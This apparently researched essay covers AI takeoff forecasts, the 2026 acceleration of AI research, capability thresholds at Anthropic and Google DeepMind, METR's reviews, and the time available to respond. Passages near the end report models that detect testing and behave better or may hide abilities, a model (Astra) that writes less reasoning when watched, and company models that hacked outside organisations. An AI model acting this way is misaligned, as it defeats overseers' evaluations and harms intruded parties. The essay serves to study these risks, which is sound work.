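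Over a longer period, extending the trend underestimated progress. Todd (2026) checked 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, followed by experts. Todd's own March 2025 figures for a "continuation of trend" by the end of 2026 were also too low, as was METR's old seven-month trend. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

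People who expected AI to stall have made the least accurate forecasts so far. Extending recent trends has worked quite well for forecasts a year ahead, but less well over periods long enough for developers to find a new method.

### The olympiad gold medal

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky found a near-term question they disagreed on, which was whether an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

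AI systems from OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won their bet. Both systems solved five of the six problems and missed the last, which was the hardest by the rule Christiano had set.

Yudkowsky's probability was twice as high, so by a simple Bayesian update, someone who had trusted the two equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. A failure to win gold would have been much weaker evidence for Christiano, since his 92% probability of failure was only about 10% higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano said this calculation was too mechanical, because neither of them had thought about the question for long. Both had considered a gold medal unlikely, while a play-money market that opened after Christiano's post traded between 40% and 58% early on, closer to the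 outcome than either forecast.

Christiano had said beforehand that if he lost, he would perhaps raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. But he also explained that the outcome would have little bearing on whether progress is continuous. His theory allowed for jumps in automated theorem proving, because few people had invested in it and there was no trend to extrapolate.

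The way AI reached gold fits gradual progress fairly well. An AI had reached silver-medal standard in July 2024, a year earlier, and Christiano had always considered a silver or bronze more likely. He was wrong about how soon AI would win gold, but progress toward it was visible beforehand. Yudkowsky complained that he had offered several predictions that better separated their theories, such as whether the world economy would double over a four-year period before the world ended. Those predictions can hardly be tested before it is too late to learn from the results.

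### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, coding agents begin to speed up AI research substantially in early 2027, AI passes human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, was known for a 2021 essay about what AI would look like by 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that the essay got nearly everything right, apart from some dates and an expected flood of AI propaganda. (Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, also helped to write the scenario.)

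*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compared the first nine months of the AI 2027 scenario with actual events and found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion several months later than predicted. AI Futures Project also lowered its estimate of how much AI was speeding up research.

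The 65% figure depends on several choices. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The time horizon at 80% success was on pace with the group's model but grew at only 66% of the pace shown in its published graph, which contained an error. The group also graded its own work, though it published the numbers and the result was unflattering.

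At 65% of the scenario's pace, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

By November 2026 the group thought AI-driven research acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. That judgment relies on METR's estimate for Anthropic. In *AI 2027*, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. If the true figure is nearer 1.3, the low end of METR's range, events are probably behind the scenario.

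AI systems look well behind *AI 2027* on another measure. In February the group calculated that a trajectory as fast as *AI 2027* would bring an 80% time horizon of about 120 hours (three working weeks) by the end of 2026. METR's best public figure is 27 hours at 50% success. If the 80% horizon is about a fifth of that, as usual, it is about five hours, some 16 months behind at the current doubling time. METR's 80% horizons are unreliable and companies have better unreleased models, but these probably don't explain the whole difference. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the same criticism more strongly, using the lengths of tasks that agents complete inside OpenAI.

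Both comparisons could be right. AI might speed up research a great deal by helping people with many short tasks, well before it can reliably do long ones alone. In that case, the scenario was roughly right about the speed of research but wrong about how AI would increase it.

### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's assessment led many people to shorten their forecasts. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had expected a superhuman AI researcher, one that can take over AI research, in about 2030, and now expects it in 2027. According to a summary by Zvi, Lifland's colleagues agree that 2027 is likely, and they put the chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The group named METR's report as its biggest single reason for shortening its forecasts. Kokotajlo had given only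 about a 4% chance that benchmark trends would accelerate as they did.

Christiano's forecast attracted more attention because he had long been the leading defender of gradual progress. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. Patel describes superintelligence as AI powerful enough to overthrow the government. Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in that year at closer to 10% than 1%. In lectures published by Christiano and Wiblin, he argues that AI is starting to automate AI research as it has already automated mathematics, and that developments over the previous three to six months resemble what one might expect shortly before a disaster. He also says there is no quantitative model or set of similar past events for deriving the probability of a takeover.

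Earlier in 2026, Patel, who interviews many AI researchers on his podcast, thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he said he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

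In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about the software intelligence explosion, which depends on the most uncertain quantity in the growth models. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence that better AI could keep improving itself through many orders of magnitude. Kokotajlo thinks that full automation of AI research is close, that progress will then probably speed up a lot, and that weaknesses such as slow learning will quickly disappear.

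In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that changes in people and organisations will mostly determine how fast AI affects the world. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and on open-ended ones. Even if a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027 as forecast, that wouldn't refute their view unless large effects followed quickly. The revenue results are some evidence against slow adoption, since even a group with unusually short timelines expected only half of the actual figure. But $30 billion is still tiny compared with the world economy.

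Many of the new forecasts respond to the same partly redacted report, so they are less independent than they look. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the forecasters as a small world and says the forecasts with the shortest timelines are outliers even within it. Zvi thinks many people were catching up with what they should have concluded months earlier, and he puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

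These forecasts have also moved in both directions. Members of the AI Futures Project moved their dates later during 2025, and in February Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029. Then, in November, they moved their dates sharply earlier. Revising a forecast on new evidence is reasonable, but swings of several years within ten months suggest that the dates could move just as far after the next report.

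### Gradual progress and short forecasts

Christiano can expect superintelligence within a year or two and still think that capabilities improve continuously. Suppose AI research now moves at twice its old speed, and the speed doubles every four months as AI does more of the work. Each month would be only about 19% faster than the one before, but the next year would bring almost seven years of progress at the old rate, and the following six months would bring another 14 years. If a company released a new model every month, the model at the end of the first year would be ahead of the previous one by only about 16 months of progress at the old rate, far less than the ten years that AI Impacts counts as a large jump.

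The numbers are invented, but they show that a steep curve can make a forecast timeline very short, even without a break in the trend. Steady but rapid progress can do the same if AI is already close to the level in question.

Christiano's economic version of a slow takeoff is harder to reconcile with his new forecast, because takeoff would be fast by his own definition if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and soon transformed the economy. But he already gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance in 2021, so the new forecast is less of a reversal than the headlines suggest.

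### Judging people by their record

The Forecasting Research Institute's four AI questions show how easy it is to read too much into a track record. Besides MATH and MMLU, they covered a reading test and the olympiad. Superforecasters gave the eventual reading result a 20.1% chance and experts gave it 43.5%. For the olympiad result, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. If the four results were independent, we could multiply the probabilities, and the superforecasters would have given the whole set about one chance in 32,000 and the experts about one in 500. The evidence would then favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

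But the four results weren't independent, because language models improved faster than expected and this raised all four scores. If we treat the results as one surprise and use only the olympiad result, the evidence is less than 4 to 1. Most AI forecasts have this problem, because a few advances, such as larger models and reasoning, affect almost every benchmark.

Accuracy on short-term questions is also weak evidence of who is right about the long term. In the institute's tournament, short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with views about existential risk. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Epoch AI notes that someone like Erdil can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think they are a poor measure of how close full automation is. Forecasters with very different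 long-term views can therefore make nearly the same predictions for next year.

Even the decisive event, an intelligence explosion before 2029, would be only weak evidence for one forecaster over another. If Kokotajlo gave it a 50% chance and Erdil 20%, the evidence would favour Kokotajlo by 2.5 to 1 if it happened, and Erdil by only 1.6 to 1 if it didn't.

More frequent and more specific forecasts would help. Sarma and colleagues recommend holding tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away and tracking how accurate each type of forecaster is. Erdil has offered some forecasts for 2027, including AI that can beat any game on Steam, a large video game store, and AI that can control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed. These are easy to check, although success at them would not show that an intelligence explosion was near.

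Forecasts of research acceleration itself would be more useful. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes a pilot study of such forecasts. METR ran the study because some economic models imply that automation could compress many years of progress into months. Few people seem to have expected the recent acceleration. According to Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own team had not expected a substantial one, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. If forecasters now gave probabilities that research at a named company would speed up by more than 3 times by the end of 2027, measured on an agreed index against an agreed earlier period, the result would be direct evidence of whether AI's help is compounding.

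## Whether dangerous capability would be recognised in time

Hardly anyone forecast the acceleration of 2026, so people can't count on forecasts alone for warning of a dangerous ability. AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds, which work only if progress is smooth enough for tests to catch a model before it becomes dangerous.

### Thresholds and margins

A developer first describes an ability that would make a model dangerous without stronger safeguards, such as helping a hacker attack critical infrastructure. It then picks tests to approximate that ability, and a score to approximate the threshold at which the model would need those safeguards. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's researchers say they would typically use such tests to argue that a model can't be misused in this way because it lacks the ability. While scores stay below the threshold,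 the company can do without the safeguards, but it forecasts when a model will reach the threshold and tries to have them ready by then.

Tests happen at intervals, and safeguards take time to build. The alarm therefore has to go off some way below the dangerous level, leaving a margin for whatever progress AI makes in the meantime. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when its time horizon reaches 100 hours, and up to six months can pass between the last reassuring test and the day the safeguards are ready. The alarm would have to go off at these levels:

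| Time horizons double every | Growth in six months | Alarm goes off at |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8-fold | 55 hours |
| 3.6 months | 3.2-fold | 31 hours |
| 1.8 months | 10-fold | 10 hours |

A company that set its warning threshold at 55 hours when the doubling time was seven months would have only about three months to act at the current pace.

The margin must be much wider to allow for jumps. If a new model might also land a year ahead of the current trend, the alarm would have to be set at about 3 hours. GPT-5 passed that level in August 2025, so the alarm would have been on since then and would not help anyone decide when to act.

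### Google DeepMind's assumption

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* is unusually explicit that the company's plan relies on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general AI ability rises fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, without large jumps relative to those inputs. If this holds, the company can test its safety methods on each generation of models and correct mistakes as they appear. It also needs to prepare only for abilities that could plausibly emerge over the next few increases in scale.

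If the assumption fails, the margins have to be wider. A company can deal with some surprises through emergency efforts, but Google DeepMind's researchers consider this too expensive as a general strategy. If progress were completely unpredictable, they say, adequate protection would be "economically infeasible". They can accept sudden improvements on three conditions:

- A model doesn't go from complete failure at a task to reliable success in one step.
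- Surprises are rare enough to handle at a reasonable cost.
- Each surprise affects a narrow ability, so that the model's other weaknesses still limit the harm it can do.

One study predicted average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the computing power. In another, predictions of combined benchmark scores across a tenfold increase in computing power were off by as much as 20 points. An error that large could easily put a model's predicted score on the wrong side of a threshold. Both studies also concern averages, but individual abilities can appear much more abruptly.

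The commentary *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans* calls the assumption "scary as all hell". That reaction is understandable, but AI progress has mostly been continuous on broad measures so far, and no company could prepare for every possible AI at once.

The speed of progress in calendar time is a bigger problem. Google DeepMind's assumption puts no limit on progress per month. Its researchers accept that AI able to do expert-level AI research might cause what looks like a jump over calendar time, even if progress stays smooth relative to the research effort behind it. They hope AI will be doing much of the safety work by then, so that testing speeds up too, but this will happen only if companies give enough of that labour to testing. A schedule set in months will not speed up unless someone changes it. Anthropic's policy, for example, is to publish a risk report every three to six months.

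### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

The best record of a threshold in practice comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the abilities the company worries about and how it intends to respond. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reports that the 2025 version called for stronger protections if a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, or speed up AI progress too much. Anthropic later put a number on "too much", which Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes as AI speeding up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By that point, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development.

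These plans aren't binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls the current version of the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. The model had maxed out most of the autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the survey's design and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it, a possibility Anthropic had missed in its argument.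 Five months later, METR found a speed-up much like this at Anthropic.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it based this on its own tests and on the lack of public reports, since the model's release, that the model had automated an important field. Anthropic had reached the right answer without good enough evidence. Some of the better evidence came from releasing the model and seeing what happened, which would be a bad way to find out that a model is dangerous.

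Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July. It rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less conviction than before because its best task-based tests had saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Its models' abilities had been growing faster than a linear trend. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said AI was making its research significantly faster. The company said this did not yet meet its standard of "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress", as quoted in a blog post on the report, *AI hallucinating misleading information*.

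METR had begun its investigation at Anthropic two days before that report came out. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold and that the public report had understated the acceleration. According to Zvi, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, read the findings alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company seemed to be past the threshold.

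On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. The threshold is met if the company either observes a doubling or expects one, and Anthropic said it expected one. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

### Twice as fast as what?

Some of this disagreement may come from the definition of "twice as fast", which could mean twice as fast as research was in the past or twice as fast as it would be today without AI.

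METR's central estimates imply that Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before, and would be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. AI therefore makes its research about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. This puts Anthropic at the threshold by the first standard, which compares its current pace with its earlier pace, but below it by the second, which compares its current pace with its pace without AI. METR considers an overall speed-up of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times realistic, and across that range the speed-up due to AI runs from about 1.2 to 2.1 times. The policy's wording seems closer to the first standard, but Benzinga summarises the August report using the second.

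Even with an agreed definition, the measurements couldn't settle whether the threshold had been crossed, because METR's estimate of 1.9 times has a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and the threshold of 2 is well inside it. A company that waits until the whole interval is above 2 will recognise the crossing long after it has happened. An early-warning threshold makes more sense if the company acts once a crossing is plausible. Anthropic was late by that standard if METR is right about the July models.

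### Tests without an upper limit

A test can show that a model lacks an ability only if the model fails at something. When a model passes nearly everything, researchers say the test has saturated. The score then shows the least the model can do but gives no useful upper limit. For example, leading models have scored between 88% and 93% on the exam benchmark MMLU since 2024, and correct answers can't raise their scores much further because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

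Lee explains that METR's tests saturate differently, with estimates that keep rising but become extremely uncertain. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, covers 3.7 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the current pace, which is more than twice the six-month margin in the example above. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR was already calling its January set of tasks nearly saturated in its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February.

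Longer tasks are the obvious solution. METR pays at least $50 an hour to the programmers it times, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Two successful attempts at each of 50 such tasks would cost at least $800,000, or about twice that if half of all attempts failed, as they did on METR's earlier tasks. This is a lot for a non-profit but very little for the companies whose models METR tests. Anthropic, for example, had revenue of about $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check*.

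Finding the people and the time would be harder. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take on tasks lasting several weeks, since they might have to quit their jobs. A 160-hour attempt takes about a month of full-time work, and AI time horizons now grow by about a fifth in that time. Designing the tasks and repeating failed attempts would take much longer. METR added longer tasks in its November update, but Kinniment and colleagues still used the phrase "getting harder to measure" in the title.

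Other methods also have problems. METR now considers its randomised trials with programmers unreliable, partly because some programmers won't take part, or won't include certain tasks, if they might have to work without AI. METR's investigation of Anthropic was much more informative than a staff survey, but it took 11 weeks and covered one company.

Models might also do badly on tests on purpose. METR says that AI systems can typically tell when they are being tested and behave better when they notice, so it is studying whether they could also hide their abilities. If they could, even perfectly smooth test scores would offer little reassurance, because the scores would miss any abilities the models hid.

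### Models that only the company can see

Google DeepMind's researchers expect users to find abilities that the company misses, because many people will try many different things. This is one of the best arguments for releasing models gradually, but it doesn't apply to models that only a company's own staff can use.

Unreleased models matter most for AI research, because they can speed it up without anyone outside the company using them. In August, Anthropic disclosed a system called Model 2 that it had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The Indian Express attributes the acceleration METR found to unreleased models like this one. A company that tested its models only before releasing them would test them too late to catch this danger.

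Including the newest internal models raised the estimate of Anthropic's speed-up only from about 1.7 to 1.9, but that moved it from clearly below the threshold to almost exactly on it. Companies can also get more out of the same model by running it with more computing power. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted by Zvi, thinks they use something like 10,000 times as much as ordinary users do.

Slow reporting widens the gap. Anthropic's August report was a month out of date when it appeared, and nearly four months passed between the report's cut-off date and the company's statement that it had met the threshold. At twice the old speed, AI would advance as much in that time as it once did in almost eight months. Outside inspection helps only partly, because Anthropic redacted a lot from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

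### Before the harm, but after the line

One can read this record as a success. An early-warning line is supposed to sit below the dangerous level, so crossing it reduces the safety margin without causing a catastrophe. Both METR and Anthropic thought the July models posed little risk. Anthropic also invited METR in, gave it far more access than outsiders usually get, and declared the threshold met five days after METR published. Anthropic relied on expected progress when it made that declaration, so it used the threshold as intended, as a warning about the future.

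The less flattering reading is that people recognised the line only after models had plausibly crossed it. Anthropic was meant to have plans for better security and monitoring in place by the time models crossed it, so if METR is right about July, those plans were due that month. The public learned of the problem in November, through an investigation that Anthropic could have refused.

The second reading is more useful for judging what would happen with a dangerous model. The absence of a catastrophe is only weak evidence that the thresholds worked, because models that weren't very dangerous would have done no great harm even if nobody had tested them. Recognising a danger also doesn't guarantee that the safeguards against it will work. Anthropic disclosed in August that, for eleven months, it had failed to notice a gap in the filters meant to stop its models from helping people make biological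 weapons.

The delay matters more as research speeds up. If AI research moved ten times as fast as it used to, another four-month delay in recognising a threshold would span more than three years of progress at the old rate. Companies could shorten the delay by reporting on each model when their own staff begin to use it, instead of waiting for the next scheduled report.

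## Whether there would be time to respond

The speed of takeoff affects who will respond to a danger once people recognise it. In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, Buck Shlegeris (2022) argued that this changes what safety research is for. In a slow takeoff, many of the problems of aligning very powerful AI appear first in weaker systems that can't cause a catastrophe. Companies want those systems to work, so many engineers who have never worried about extinction will work on the problems too. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022, so the few people who already worry about it have to do most of the research, and do it beforehand.

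Preparing for a fast takeoff is like ordinary research, in which people find a technical problem and try to solve it. Preparing for a slow one also involves guessing which problems other people will notice and working on the ones they'll miss. Shlegeris gives the example of using current AI systems to help people evaluate new ones. Alignment researchers had proposed several elaborate versions of this, but Shlegeris came to think that companies would use the simple versions anyway because the idea is obvious. On this view, the researchers' main contribution was to work out how far such methods could go.

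So far, 2026 looks more like Shlegeris's slow takeoff. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had hacked outside organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Many more people are now working on the problem. Anthropic, for example, is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, but even a large response can come too late.

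### The case for starting early

In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI explained that it used to expect a single moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, it could prepare only by treating weak systems as if they were dangerous, as it did when it held back GPT-2 in 2019. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, with the first AGI as one of them, and thinks it can learn how to make the next system safe by releasing the current one and seeing what goes wrong.

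OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had earlier argued that the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay by two people outside the company, tries to make the best case for this:

1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer, because people have time to adapt and can use each generation of AI to help align the next.
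2. It is also more likely if AI arrives soon. Only a few companies are at the frontier now, so they could coordinate more easily. There is also less of a "compute overhang", a stock of unused computing power that could allow a sudden jump once somebody puts it to use.
3. A month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, because researchers can study very powerful systems and governments can see what they are regulating.

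If all this is true, it could be worth reaching advanced AI sooner in exchange for a longer takeoff. Even so, according to the essay, a late, slow takeoff would be better still if people could arrange one.

One commenter objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, since its speed depends mostly on the technology. Companies can more easily make takeoff start sooner. Another commenter guessed that a pause would gain about six months now and lose about three later. By that estimate, a pause is worthwhile unless a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it. A third thought time during takeoff was ten times as valuable for alignment research as time before it, which would make the same pause a mistake, but nobody has measured this ratio.

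Contrary to the argument about computing power, moving early didn't keep the stock of hardware small. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), the world's supply of AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the beginning of 2022. Rapid progress made AI companies want more chips and gave investors a reason to pay for them. Much of this hardware is already in use, but if AI found far more efficient algorithms, a software intelligence explosion could run on all of it.

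### Response times in doublings

We can measure how long a response takes by how many times AI time horizons would double before it takes effect. In July 2026 Illinois enacted the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. The audits begin in 2028, about 18 months later. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will double five times in that period, and AI will be completing tasks 32 times as long. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, the tasks would be only about six times as long.

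Here are some other responses, assuming that capabilities keep improving at the current rate throughout:

| Response | Time taken | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI discloses that its AI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, after Hugging Face detects an intrusion | 1 week | 0.06 | 5% |
| Anthropic delays its next large training run | 6 weeks | 0.4 | 30% |
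| Google discloses that its AI broke into three companies in May | about 4 months | 1.1 | 2.2-fold |
| Experts update a report once a year | 12 months | 3.3 | 10-fold |
| Illinois goes from signing its law to starting audits | about 18 months | 5 | 32-fold |

*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) explains that the International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries back, published an update nine months after its first edition because its experts found even a yearly cycle too slow. Illinois's audits will also be annual, so the time horizon of a company's models could grow tenfold between one audit and the next.

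These numbers don't show how much more dangerous AI becomes while people are responding. One doubling might give it a far more important ability than the next. The rate may also change. If the doubling time halved, 18 months would bring ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase.

The calculation may also make institutions look slower than they are. Companies can start preparing for an audit as soon as a law passes, and several responses can happen at once. Much of the delay also happens only once. After a state has auditors with the power to inspect a company, they might be able to look into a new problem within weeks. It therefore makes sense to create such powers before anyone knows exactly what they will be needed for.

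### Why a six-week delay buys two or three days

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Mathur reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) reports that, according to the AI Futures Project's model, this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Stopping all progress for six weeks would have delayed them by about six weeks.

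The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research. Its researchers can keep testing new algorithms and improving existing models, and they can apply what they learn to the delayed run. They mainly lose six weeks of the new model's help with research. If that help would have made research 6% faster (an invented figure), they would lose about two and a half days of progress.

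Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to do research on making models more capable. Lifland expects this shorter wait to matter more if the company keeps it throughout takeoff, because it slows the feedback loop again with every new model. In the group's model, the 14-day wait delays AI that fully automates AI research by a median of about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants a law that requires a wait of 60 to 90 days. If that wait started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide ranges, and they depend on how much AI speeds up research, because a waiting period works only by withholding AI's help.

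Outsiders cannot check that the delay happened because, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. The critic still accepts that something in the schedule changed, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in an October securities filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway.

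But the number of days by which the delay sets back capabilities is a poor measure of what it achieved. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. If the delay helped the company finish this work before it trained a more dangerous model, it may have been far more useful than a setback of two or three days suggests.

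### Using AI to do the alignment research

AI companies hope to get much more safety work done each month by having AI do it. Whether that is enough depends on how much AI also speeds up capabilities research.

Suppose that, at the old rate of progress, AI would become dangerous in six years, and the alignment work needed to make it safe would also take six years. If AI makes both capabilities and alignment research four times as fast, both finish in 18 months. If it makes alignment research only twice as fast, dangerous AI still arrives in 18 months, but only half of the alignment work is done by then. If AI can't help with a fifth of the alignment work, and people can't start that part early, the work as a whole can never go more than five times as fast, however good AI becomes at the rest.

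*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues for optimism on the grounds that checking alignment research is much easier than doing it, and that AI can help with that research before becoming dangerous. People would use a fairly safe model to help build a better one, then use that to help build the next. This plan requires continuous progress, because each model has to be good enough to help with its successor. People would also have to be able to tell whether the help is any good, and one commenter doubted that they could once AI was smarter than they were.

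AI probably helps most where results are easy to check. For example, a programmer can test a fix for a security flaw by showing that an attack works before the fix and fails afterwards. Mathur reports that Claude is also helping Anthropic write secure replacements for outside software. AI does worse where success is a matter of judgement, as METR found with the evaluations that models designed for it. Capabilities researchers face similar problems in choosing what to study, but they can at least measure whether a new training method improves a model's scores. Alignment researchers have no equally good measure of whether a model would behave well if it had the chance to seize power.

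People also need to trust the model helping them. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, describes tests in which OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it that somebody was reading. The testers said they couldn't tell whether it was safe. A model like that could still find bugs, but people would be unwise to accept its opinion on whether its successor is aligned.

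Companies may also have to slow capabilities progress for the plan to work. *Being Against Handoverism* discusses computer scientist Boaz Barak's version, in which people use aligned AI to monitor other AI and keep any misaligned systems well behind. Barak thinks this would fail at the present rate of progress and would require a cap on that rate, but doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Lifland doubts that the world is only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI's help.

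### Slowing now or later

Christiano, who considers superintelligence within a year a serious possibility, argued in November for slowing AI down now. The idea, in Christiano and Wiblin's published lectures, is to slow down until companies and governments have the security, risk management and institutions to slow down again later, when it matters most. If people can slow AI down only once, it might seem best to wait until the danger is close and there are powerful systems to study.

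Weak security is the main obstacle to waiting. Suppose a company builds a very powerful AI, realises that it may be dangerous and decides not to use it. In an interview quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano thinks there is a good chance that the model or the methods for building it would leak or be stolen. A thief might be less careful, and the company would then have a strong reason to end its pause so as not to fall behind. The same theft a year earlier would give the thief a weaker model. Christiano also doubts that companies would notice in time that things were going wrong.

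Others think it is too early to pause. Erdil said so in his debate with Kokotajlo, which Patel subtitled "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake." A pause would delay new medicines and cost companies a lot of money. Voters who saw no good reason for it might demand its end within a year and refuse to support another when the danger was greater. Computing power would also keep piling up during a pause on large training runs, so progress could jump afterwards.

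AI safety rules currently seem to have broad public support in the United States. Wiblin says in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans want the government to keep such rules even if they slow development. Only 2% think AI is advancing too slowly. But survey respondents haven't felt the effects of a pause, and their support might fall once they did. Wiblin expects more measures to win majority support in both parties, so waiting might make a strong law easier to pass, but it would also leave less time to put the law into effect. If a law took as long as Illinois's to start working, Congress would have to pass it five doublings before it was needed.

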